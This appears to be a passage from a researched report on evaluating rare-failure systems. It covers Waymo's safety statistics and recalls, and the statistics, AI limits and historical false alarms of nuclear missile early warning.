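Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury figure and doesn't report them separately. It says its cars have not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, found no fatal crashes in the federal reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Since then, at least three fatal crashes have involved Waymo's driverless cars.

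On January 19, 2025, a Waymo was stopped at a red light in San Francisco when another car hit it from behind at high speed. The six-car pile-up killed one person and injured five, according to a summary on SegmentFault. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, calls it the first fatal crash involving an automated car with nobody in it.

In September 2025, a Waymo in Tempe, near Phoenix, was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian. A motorcycle hit its rear left corner and the rider fell into the road, according to the federal crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Another car then struck the motorcyclist and drove off, according to a Waymo spokesperson quoted by Boing Boing (2025).

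The third crash happened in Dallas in August 2026, after the period that Waymo's latest data cover. Police said a car hit a man, causing him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026)).

None of these accounts suggests that the Waymo started the crash. The crashes still belong in the count, because the human benchmark also includes crashes in which the driver did nothing wrong. By Waymo's definitions, the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe should be among its three serious crashes.

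If those were the only two deaths through June 2026, they are too few to show whether Waymo's cars are more or less deadly than the national average. A fleet with the national death rate would have two deaths or fewer over the same distance 43% of the time. The 95% range for Waymo's death rate runs from less than a tenth of the national rate to about two and a half times it. Even a record with no deaths would have fallen just short of the usual standard of proof, which requires 275 million miles without a death.

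More driving will narrow the range, but slowly. At the current pace, Waymo would pass 580 million miles around the end of 2027. The test for that distance allows only two deaths, and Waymo has already had three, counting the Dallas crash. The test is slightly unfair to Waymo because the national rate counts each death once, even when two or three vehicles were involved. A fairer benchmark would be somewhat higher, but Waymo would still need many more miles. For now, its best evidence about deaths is indirect, such as the low number of serious injuries and simulations of past fatal crashes.

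### Checks from outside and the main objections

The most independent check so far comes from IIHS. Its researchers started with 1,692 federal crash records from several companies and were left with 736 after removing duplicates, crashes on private property and minor incidents such as running over small debris. After reading each description, they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police about only 22% of these crashes if the car had carried no expensive sensors or well-known company name.

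Of these, 64 involved Waymo's cars in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the company's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas, and its injury crash rate 81% below. Waymo had reached almost the same injury figure by adding unreported crashes to the human count, whereas IIHS removed minor crashes from Waymo's. The agreement makes it less likely that the 32% correction alone produced the result.

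The figures for individual cities agree less closely. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. These figures include crashes that only damaged property. Waymo (2025) warns that California's police records leave out many such crashes, which would make human drivers in San Francisco look safer than they are. IIHS also made its comparisons across whole urban areas, without adjusting for the busier streets where robotaxis work.

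Insurance claims allow a comparison that doesn't depend on police records. In a peer-reviewed study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars drove 3.8 million miles with 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. A later study covering 25 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. When the researchers compared Waymo only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. The studies are not fully independent, since three of the first study's six authors also worked on Waymo's crash study.

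Waymo's own researchers wrote much of the rest of the evidence. The company says that journals have peer-reviewed its methods and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. Outsiders can compare its crash list with the federal reports, but they have to trust its mileage figures. But Waymo would have had to overstate its miles more than fivefold for its true injury rate to match that of human drivers.

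Another objection is that the average driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones. Waymo answers that it wants to measure the effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both points are reasonable, but a passenger still can't tell whether a Waymo is safer than a careful taxi driver. If careful drivers have half as many crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo would have 64% fewer injury crashes per mile than careful drivers, and 90% fewer serious ones.

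An empty robotaxi also has nobody inside to hurt, which lowers the injury count even if the driving is no safer. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that trigger an airbag are down by the same 82%. Robotaxis may also drive at different hours from other cars, which could skew the comparison because crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo can't adjust for this because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

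The evidence is weakest for places unlike the five metropolitan areas in the data. Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles account for 89% of the miles, and none of the five areas gets much snow. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it was preparing for driverless operation in Denver, which gets a lot of snow. Its record elsewhere shows, at best, that the company prepares well for new cities.

Waymo also combines the miles driven by every software version it has used into its total of 271 million. Mobileye's researchers think the count should restart with every software change, which would give each version far fewer miles. Waymo replies that splitting the record would leave too few crashes to compare, and that it assesses each new version before release. More than half of the miles date from after September 2025, so the total mostly reflects recent software, but an average over many versions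 can still hide a fault that one of them introduced.

### Companies that publish less

The same comparison is impossible for other robotaxi companies. Robotaxi companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not miles driven. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but Teoh and colleagues report that other operators of highly automated vehicles release no mileage figures or only very limited ones. The study's sample contained 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, which General Motors owned, and 10 for Zoox, but these counts can't be converted into crash rates without the mileage.

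In *Autonomous driving safety*, a 2026 discussion of Waymo's figures on an investors' forum, one contributor notes that Tesla publishes its own safety report and describes itself as a competitor in robotaxis. To compare that report with Waymo's, a reader would need to know which crashes Tesla counted, how many of the miles were on freeways, and how many were driven without a human supervisor. The number of unsupervised miles matters most, because supervisors may have prevented some crashes during the other miles.

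Even the federal crash reports have become less complete. Since June 2025, companies often no longer have to report a collision that injures no one and causes less than $1,000 of damage, unless their car was the one that hit something. Waymo has stopped comparing its minor crashes with those of human drivers because no data on human drivers follow the same rule. IIHS considers the current reporting system too poor to continuously monitor a large expansion, and Teoh and colleagues doubt that researchers can keep reading the crash descriptions by hand as the fleets grow.

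### What the road revealed

Real use has also produced failures that companies had not found, or had not fixed, before they removed the driver. In 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which dragged them and probably made their injuries worse. Teoh and colleagues count this as one of two crashes that were enough to shut down a company's automated-driving programme. The other was in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Tests of collision avoidance normally end at the impact, so to find the Cruise fault in advance, engineers would also have had to test what the car did afterwards with an injured person caught against it.

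City-wide events are even harder to test. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, groups of Waymo's cars stopped and stayed at intersections. Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* reports that they were following the standard procedure and treating a dark signal as a four-way stop. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child* reports that the stranded cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes and that staff had to retrieve at least 63 of them. A rule that works at one broken traffic light can fail when every light in the area is out. The blackout also stopped many cars at once, and the usual mileage formulas do not account for shared failures of this kind.

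In April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio drove into a flooded stretch of road. Its software had detected that the water might be too deep but only slowed the car down. Over five weeks that spring, Waymo's cars entered closed construction zones at least 13 times. In the first case, in Phoenix, a car entered a ramp despite a sign closing it. Waymo restricted freeway driving, but its cars later drove into active construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In June, the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). In November, *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), from the Albanian news site Albeu, reported that California had barred Waymo from the state's freeways. If the report is right, the ban covers the roads that Waymo's safety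 comparison leaves out.

Most of these failures hardly affect the crash statistics. The Verge Today makes this point about a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. If a patient dies because an ambulance arrives late, the robotaxi's part in the death won't appear in any crash report.

Even when a crash is counted, the count may not show whether the car drove well. On January 23, 2026, a nine-year-old ran out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. A Waymo braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo says that, according to a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. But quick braking doesn't show whether the car should have been more cautious before the child ran out, given the time of day and the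 children nearby, and NHTSA is investigating that question.

### A fault, a fix and a second investigation

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how the cycle of failure and correction works. When an American school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side, drivers must stop and wait because children may be crossing the road.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces the fault to a software update dated August 20, 2025. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo's software already had a feature that kept its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. After the update, a car could stop correctly for a school bus, then drive on while the stop arm was still out because the software determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.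 Each part may have looked sensible on its own. A test that ended once the car had stopped would have missed the problem.

Waymo began using the release widely in mid-September. On September 22, one of its cars slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continued too early. Waymo's own monitoring detected this, and the company later identified it as the first known case. By the end of that month, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver, but the miles driven before August provided no evidence about this fault because it didn't exist yet.

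After media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus, NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause the same month. On October 30, the company decided not to wait for the next regular release, and it updated every affected car between November 5 and 17. Waymo diagnosed and fixed the fault less than two months after the first known case, which is fast for a vehicle fault. This speed was possible because school buses are common, the violations were easy to see, and no car had hit anyone.

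There were soon signs that the repair might not have worked. On November 24, an NHTSA official asked Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented, and whether it had stopped driving while children were travelling to and from school, as the district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to The Robot Report, the district said that five of the incidents happened after Waymo had assured it that updates would solve the problem. In one of the 19, a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road.

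Waymo decided on December 2 to issue a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles and filed it eight days later. No car had to go to a workshop because all of them already had the new software. The company knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault.

The same failure then happened for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles, driven by humans, also passed the bus. Waymo's software had stopped correctly and requested help, and changing the driving software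 alone could not prevent a human assistant from giving the wrong answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a second investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The November 2025 fix therefore did not end the violations, although NHTSA has not yet established why they continued.

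Waymo says it has since made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but citations are an incomplete measure. Schools close for the summer, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation and pursue it. The first known case, in September 2025, didn't lead to a citation. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which Waymo's cars passed illegally.

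## Why can a warning system for rare events not be tested as a car is?

Waymo noticed its school-bus fault within weeks because its cars meet school buses every day. The crews who watch for a nuclear attack on North America see missile launches about as often, but none has been the attack that the system exists to detect. On a quiet shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, they typically see six to 20 launches, according to Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, and a regional war can add hundreds in a day.

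### From launch to warning

A large rocket burns hot enough for an infrared satellite to detect it from about 36,000 kilometres above the Earth. The main American satellites that do this belong to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, SBIRS is the fastest detector of launches and can also determine a missile's type, its speed when the engine burns out, its path and its likely point of impact. When two satellites detect the rocket's plume from different angles, computers can calculate its position in three dimensions.

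The engines burn for only a few minutes. After that, ground radars have to find the missile as it coasts through space. The United States has such radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Britain. Its crews look for agreement between satellites and radars before they treat a launch as a confirmed threat. They call this dual phenomenology because heat and radar echoes are different physical phenomena. A fault in one kind of sensor shouldn't show up in the other.

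Hayes reconstructs the procedure from a 2011 US Strategic Command manual, which the military released in redacted form and may since have replaced. In the manual, detection means picking out a launch from background such as the aurora and solar glare, and discrimination means working out whether the missile threatens the United States or its allies. A control station at Buckley combines the satellite data into reports. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, then judges whether North America is under attack. Higgins (2025) notes in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* that the president might have less than 20 minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

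The people in this chain also rely on information that the warning sensors don't provide. When Russia fired a ballistic missile at a target near the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, there was no concern about a nuclear attack. According to an analyst quoted in The Star's *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024), this was because nobody had seen Russia moving warheads or preparing other forces.

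### What ordinary use tests

Regional wars have tested parts of this system in real use. *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians* (Grim, 2025) reports that the Space Force unit that runs it tracked thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years. In April 2024, Iran launched more than 150 missiles towards Israel within hours, and that October it launched nearly 200. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026) reports that a crew using lessons from the first attack cut processing times by more than 38% in the second. SBIRS and an older generation of satellites warned American and Israeli forces of both attacks, according to *Space-Based Infrared System* (Air & Space Forces Magazine).

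The Space Force supplied the performance figures, but the events were real and their outcomes soon became known. Analysts could therefore learn from them much as Waymo's engineers learn from a crash. Hayes describes how analysts score regional warnings on ten measures, which the military has blacked out. Failing to report a missile that meets the criteria counts as a "mission failure" by the operator.

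In regional warning, though, short-range missiles arrive so quickly that commanders want the fastest possible report and accept that more reports will be false. For a nuclear attack, by contrast, the manual calls for warning that is both timely and "unambiguous", although it acknowledges that no setting can eliminate false reports. Hayes thinks it may be delusional to base decisions on the idea that such information will be unambiguous.

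A nuclear attack would also look different. It could combine intercontinental missiles with missiles launched from submarines near the coast, and it would probably come during a crisis, when unusual military activity has already changed what the sensors detect. The attacker might have spent years planning how to blind the satellites, jam the radars or overwhelm the crews with decoys. Unlike the cyclists a Waymo car meets, an attacker has every reason to study the system for weaknesses and to hold back the most effective methods until the attack.

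Some of the equipment exists only for use during an attack. In April 2025, the Space Force accepted new mobile ground stations, which Space Systems Command (2025) says are designed to function "through contested and degraded conditions". Engineers can cut a station's links and see whether it recovers, but they can't test how it would perform while someone was destroying the rest of the network.

### Counting attacks that never came

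A general who wants 95% confidence that the system would miss at most one attack in 100 would need to see it detect 299 attacks in a row. The formula for miles without a failure, C = 1 − Rⁿ, gives this number when R is the sensitivity, 0.99, and n is the number of attacks detected without a miss, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

The tester of a warning system has no attacks on record to test it against. With n = 0, Rⁿ is 1, so her confidence, 1 − Rⁿ, is zero whatever sensitivity R she hopes to show. The record fits a system that would detect every attack as well as it fits one that would miss them all.

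The 200 or so missiles of October 2024 don't solve her problem, because they are closer to one test than to 200. They came in one attack from one country, and the same satellites and software dealt with all of them. Test launches are separate events and give good evidence that the satellites can detect a single missile in peacetime, but she needs to know the sensitivity of the whole chain. If the satellites, the radars, the computers and the commanders each did their part in 99% of attacks, independently of each other, the chain would work in only 96%. Nobody can measure how often commanders would believe a true warning, because they have never received one.

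False alarms do happen, so testers can count them, but it takes too long to show that their rate is very low. Under the 3/n rule, a system must run for about 300 years without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that it gives fewer than one a century. A fleet of 3,000 cars accumulates 300 years of use in about five weeks. The United States has only one national warning system, so the same test would take about 300 years.

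American warning satellites have been in service for more than 50 years, according to the Mitchell Institute (2022), a research institute for air and space power. There were false alarms in that time, but even a record without any could only have shown that they occur less than once in 17 years. The equipment of the 1970s is also mostly gone, and the next generation of satellites will start with no record of its own.

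Minor alarms are much easier to count. When American crews saw a possible threat, they held a conference to evaluate it. Hayes reports that these conferences were four times as frequent in the early 1980s as in the late 1970s. Only six events led to the next level, a threat assessment conference. The public has no comparable figures for today's system.

### What a single alarm is worth

Even a general who knew the error rates would find it hard to interpret an alarm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attack occurs once a century on average, that the system detects 99% of attacks, and that on any day it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. A century has about 36,500 days, so she should expect 36.5 false alarms and 0.99 true ones. The chance that any one alarm is real is:

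0.99 / (0.99 + 36.5) = 2.6%

Better detection would hardly help, since detecting every attack would raise the figure only to 2.7%. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to 21%, because nearly all the alarms come during the long periods without an attack.

An officer who dismissed every alarm would be right 97% of the time in this example. In the real history of missile warning, he would have been right every time. His record would look the same as that of an officer with excellent judgement, even though he would also dismiss the warning of a real attack.

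The calculation also changes in a crisis. If the daily chance of an attack rose to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm would be about 50% likely to be real. But false alarms may also increase, since both sides are moving forces and perhaps interfering with each other's sensors. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, the probability would drop to 9%. The general can't determine from peacetime records which number to use.

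She doesn't know the base rate either. Intercontinental missiles have existed since 1957, and almost 70 years without a nuclear missile attack are compatible with any constant rate up to about one attack every 23 years. At that rate, the alarm in the original example would have about an 11% chance of being real.

### Adding a second sensor

Adding a second sensor can help far more than improving the first. Suppose radars have the same error rates as the satellites, and crews believe an alarm only if both give one on the same day. If their false alarms are independent, both will give one on the same day only once in a million days.

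| Illustrative system | False alarms per century | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites alone | 36.5 | 2.6% |
| Satellites and radars, fully independent | 0.04 | 96% |
| 1% of satellite false alarms also affect the radars | 0.4 | 71% |
| 10% of satellite false alarms also affect the radars | 3.7 | 21% |

Requiring two sensors to agree raises the risk of missing an attack. If each detects 99% of attacks, both will detect only 98%, which doubles the chance of a miss. The bigger weakness is the assumption that the sensors' false alarms are independent. If just one in ten of the satellites' false alarms has a cause that also affects the radars, adding the radars reduces false alarms no more than tenfold.

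Satellite and radar false alarms can easily share a cause. Both may correctly report a harmless research rocket, which people then mistake for an attack. Their data also pass through shared computers, so bad software or a corrupted file can make both seem to report an attack. Two infrared satellites are even less independent, since the same unusual reflection may cause false detections in both. Hayes points out that regional and nuclear warning use the same satellites and some of the same ground stations, so a fault can affect both.

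The second sensor may also miss a real attack. The Mitchell Institute warns that China and Russia are fielding low-flying hypersonic missiles that American ground radars have trouble tracking. The crews would then have a satellite warning without radar confirmation, which is also what a false alarm looks like. An attacker could produce the same situation by jamming a radar.

Testers can measure how often each sensor gives false alarms. Measuring how often both give one at the same time would require many such cases, and a well-designed system hardly ever has one. The 96% in the table therefore depends on engineers' understanding of how the sensors fail.

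### Machine learning without examples

Missile warning systems have used a simple kind of AI for decades. Engineers write the rules by which the software recognises a launch and calculates its path, and people check the result. SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, calls such software predictable and transparent, but notes that people have to keep updating the rules for new situations. Machine-learning software needs examples instead of written rules. It finds its own patterns in them and can pick up ones that nobody thought to write down.

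For some parts of the job, a warning system has plenty of examples to learn from. A model can learn to recognise the heat of a rocket from years of data on launches, fires, aircraft and sun glare. But there are no examples of a large nuclear attack, the event that matters most, and only a few of the crises in which one might happen. SIPRI adds that little can be learned from these few crises about a world with nine nuclear powers. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) concludes that a model trained on other crises would be more likely to miss or misread the signals of a nuclear one.

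In the debate covered by Breaking Defense in January 2025, Scharre went further, arguing that people can respond flexibly to new conditions, whereas an AI system outside its training data is effectively blind. Newer models cope better with unfamiliar problems, but there is still too little data from real attacks to check them.

Developers can fill the gap with synthetic data, which are examples that people or programs make up. Saltini, who wants nuclear powers to suspend the use of neural networks in nuclear command systems, expects that any training set would have to be mostly synthetic. A simulated attack contains only what its designers thought of. If they assume that an enemy would launch hundreds of missiles at once, the model may learn to treat a small attack as a malfunction, and it could still score perfectly on new examples from the same simulator.

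Saltini imagines a false alarm in 2029, during a war over Taiwan. An American model trained on synthetic data reports a barrage of Chinese submarine missiles. It has never made a mistake on a test launch, and the operator has no time to check, so the United States retaliates. There were no missiles. Some people later blame a submarine drill in odd weather, but the model's reasoning is too opaque for anyone to be certain. The model's perfect test record is plausible, but its success on test launches was little evidence of how it would perform that day.

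*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) bases its argument on a false alarm in 1979, when somebody loaded a training tape into a live American warning computer. A realistic tape contains the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so Lin thinks an AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported an attack. No amount of accuracy would have helped, because the data looked like an attack. Somebody had to look beyond the sensor data to discover the mistake.

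Lin is open to some uses of AI in nuclear forces. He considers a use less risky if mistakes do little harm, if civilian industry is developing something similar, if people have time to review the output, and if they can check it against ground truth. It also helps if the rest of the system can work without the AI and if someone can limit the damage when the AI fails. Predictive maintenance, in which software estimates when a part will wear out, does well on most of these points. Judging whether an attack is under way does badly on at least three: a mistake could do great harm, people have little time to review the output, and they have little ground truth to check it against.

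### What AI could improve, and what is known of its use

The case for AI is strongest where real data exist. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect readings that point to a broken sensor. These uses might be valuable because, as the base-rate example shows, false alarms are what make a warning so hard to believe.

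A filter that removes false tracks can also remove a real one. Operators could measure the benefit by counting false alarms before and after the filter was added, but nobody could measure how often it would remove real tracks in an attack with new missiles or decoys. An engineer who keeps adjusting the software to reduce false alarms may therefore be making the system worse at detecting real attacks.

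Messmer thinks that AI could also give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate by speeding up analysis, and Mineiro made the same argument against Scharre. This seems right but incomplete. If computers combined the data two minutes faster, a president could use those minutes to ask whether there was any other sign of war. Higgins warns, however, that countries may use the speed to respond faster instead.

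Higgins also suggests running several algorithms trained on different data and checking them against independent sources. This applies the two-sensor idea to software and has the same weakness. If all the algorithms were trained on simulations of nuclear attacks based on the same intelligence estimates, their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

Governments reveal little about what they already use, and Lin wrote in 2025 that nobody outside them knows how any particular country uses AI in nuclear command. SIPRI found that researchers at Russia's defence ministry regard the opacity of current models as a major constraint on using them in the country's nuclear missile forces. It also reported expert opinion that nuclear powers will probably stay with rule-based software. In November 2026, Agahi still described American early warning as semi-automated, with people interpreting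 the data.

In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for AI software that would combine radar, satellite images, video and classified reports into alerts about space and missile threats. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Each alert would carry a confidence score and go to human analysts or straight into automated processes.

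A confidence score is useful only if somebody has checked it against outcomes. Of all the alerts scored at 90%, about nine in ten should turn out to be real. Companies can check this for test launches and regional wars but not for nuclear attacks, where a score could be badly wrong. Suppose engineers train a model on equal numbers of simulated attack days and quiet days, and it has the same error rates as the system in the first example. In its training data, 99.9% of alarms are real, so it will learn to score an alarm at about 99.9%. If there is one attack a century, the correct score is 2.6%. Engineers can correct for this, but only if they know the true base rate.

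Other projects aim to predict attacks. In June 2026, The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reported that the American military was integrating AI into systems for predicting missile launches so that it could prevent them. Such predictions would be even harder to test than warnings, because if the military destroyed a missile after software predicted its launch, nobody could find out whether the prediction had been right.

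### Earthquakes are rare too, but they happen

Earthquake early warning shares some of these difficulties, and large earthquakes are rare in any one place. But about 15 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 7 or more worldwide, so in about 20 years a global network would have 299 chances to detect one. Android's phone network detects more than 299 earthquakes of all sizes in an average month.

Engineers can also check each alert against seismometer readings and damage reports, and search the same records for earthquakes the network missed. Missile-warning crews can make the same checks for test launches and regional attacks, but not for the attack they worry about most.

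Seismologists also keep recordings of past earthquakes. They can feed them into new software, second by second, and see when it would have sent a warning, so they can test every later version on the same earthquake. Google's engineers did this with the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye. Missile-warning engineers can replay the Iranian barrages, but they have no recording of a nuclear attack.

Replaying past earthquakes is a limited test for the largest ones, because instruments have recorded only five of magnitude 9 or more. Most of these happened before smartphones existed, so engineers have to estimate what today's phones would have measured. Software adjusted to fit those five earthquakes may still fail in the sixth. In this respect, the engineers are in much the same position as those who build missile-warning systems. But large and small earthquakes follow the same physical laws, and earthquake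 engineers don't face an adversary who may plan an attack to evade detection.

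## Can a system be trusted that has never met its real conditions?

Missile-warning engineers have no recording of a nuclear attack, but they have records of false alarms that looked like one. Four well-known false alarms are the best public evidence of how machines and crews behave when the screens show incoming missiles.

### Four false alarms

The radar station at Thule in Greenland had been in service for five days when, on October 5, 1960, it picked up the rising moon. Nobody had considered the moon when specifying how the system should act. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse, and an echo from the moon takes more than two and a half seconds to return. By then the radar has sent new pulses, so a computer can mistake the late echo for a quick one from something much closer. The system at NORAD indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty, according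 to Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987).

Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gives the same figure, but the incident looks less dramatic in an official history, *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, which reports that the computers predicted no impact points. Both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false. Time adds that the more than a hundred objects had no point of origin either. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was also visiting the United Nations in New York that day. Both versions may be true, since officers can disbelieve a computer that reports 99.9% certainty. Engineers later improved the filtering so that the moon would not cause another alarm.

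On November 9, 1979, American screens showed a far more convincing attack, with 1,400 Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the pattern matched an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos. It looked right because it came from a simulation designed to look real. According to the U.S. Space Force, engineers were using this simulated third world war to test new warning software and had planned to run it on an off-line backup system. The simulated missiles somehow reached the live screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon.

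The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that bomber crews boarded their planes and missile crews went on the highest alert. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. William Odom, a White House military aide, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to say that 250 missiles were coming, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. He was a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) quotes a memoir in which Robert Gates, who worked on the White House staff, later described the night.

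Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, and many accounts still repeat this. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion, because the false data came from software under test and nobody could explain how the data had reached the live displays. Hartinger (1980), a letter from NORAD's commander to the head of the Air Force, confirms that investigators could not reproduce the failure after four months. Hartinger left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD then built a separate test centre for $16 million so that engineers would no longer have to test software on the live system, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors.

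The next serious alarm came from a much simpler kind of test. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On June 3, 1980, a 46-cent chip failed and began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles on their way, then more, then none, and then a launch of intercontinental missiles.

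During a false missile alert, about 100 bomber crews received orders to start their engines, and an airborne command post took off in Hawaii. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated for the Senate and reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that every command post had recognised the error within minutes. The officers said they recognised it because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers they received followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

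NORAD kept its computers in the same configuration, hoping the fault would recur so engineers could trace it. It recurred on June 6, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Borning notes that the messages had none of the standard error checks. NORAD's staff also had no display of what their computers were sending to everyone else. Engineers later added the checks and a display, and gave the line-check messages their own format.

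The fourth alarm came on September 26, 1983, when a Soviet satellite reported five American missiles. Checks found nothing wrong with the satellite, and Stanislav Petrov's orders required him to pass the warning on. He reported a false alarm instead, because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellite had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames. Software that relied only on the satellite's data would probably have reported an attack.

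Petrov's decision stayed secret for years. When Borning published his article in 1987, he had been unable to find out whether the Soviet system had ever had a serious false alarm.

### How reassuring is this record?

Testing contributed to three false alarms in 1979 and 1980. A software test caused the first, messages sent to check the communication lines carried the false data in the second, and the third happened while engineers were trying to reproduce the second. Without real attacks, engineers have to test a warning system with simulated ones, and the more realistic these are, the more harm they can do if they reach the live screens. A separate test centre reduces this danger, but engineers are then testing a copy, which may differ from the live system in ways nobody has noticed.

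Hart and Goldwater argued that the "total system worked properly" in June 1980 because people corrected the machines' mistake, and they denied that the United States had been close to nuclear war. Borning agreed that the country had been nowhere near launching its missiles. But GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The disagreement is partly about what counts as close. Nobody was about to fire a missile, but the other side might notice 100 nuclear bombers starting their engines and misread it.

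The record includes more than four cases. Hart and Goldwater report that officers held 147 conferences on possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, and every time they correctly concluded there was no attack. By the 3/n rule, after 147 correct decisions in a row we can be 95% confident that the chance of a wrong one is below about 2%. With nearly 100 conferences a year, that would still allow two wrong decisions annually. Most of these cases were also much easier than the alarm of November 1979, so they are weak evidence about the hard ones.

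NORAD's spokesmen thought that computers or communications equipment produced false data two or three times a year, but the number was uncertain because nobody had kept records before June 1980.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, thinks officials learned too little because they blamed a cheap chip or a careless technician and overlooked the design. He also argues that the same faults could have been more dangerous at another time, such as during a Soviet missile test. This was a realistic possibility, because in March 1980 Soviet crews launched four submarine missiles in training and one appeared to be heading for the United States. If the chip had failed that day, the officers could not have said that the sensors had detected no missile.

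Hart and Goldwater also worried about the opposite mistake. They noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers decided the data were wrong, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. We can't tell from the false alarms, because they only show whether crews reject a false warning.

### Borning's argument about high alert

Borning thought that the American alarms had ended well partly because they came in fairly calm times. He argued that nobody can have much confidence in a complex system until it has been tested for a period in actual use. As far as the public knew, the American and Soviet command systems had never operated with both sides on high alert. The United States had never held a Missile Attack Conference, the highest level of its procedure, which brings in the president.

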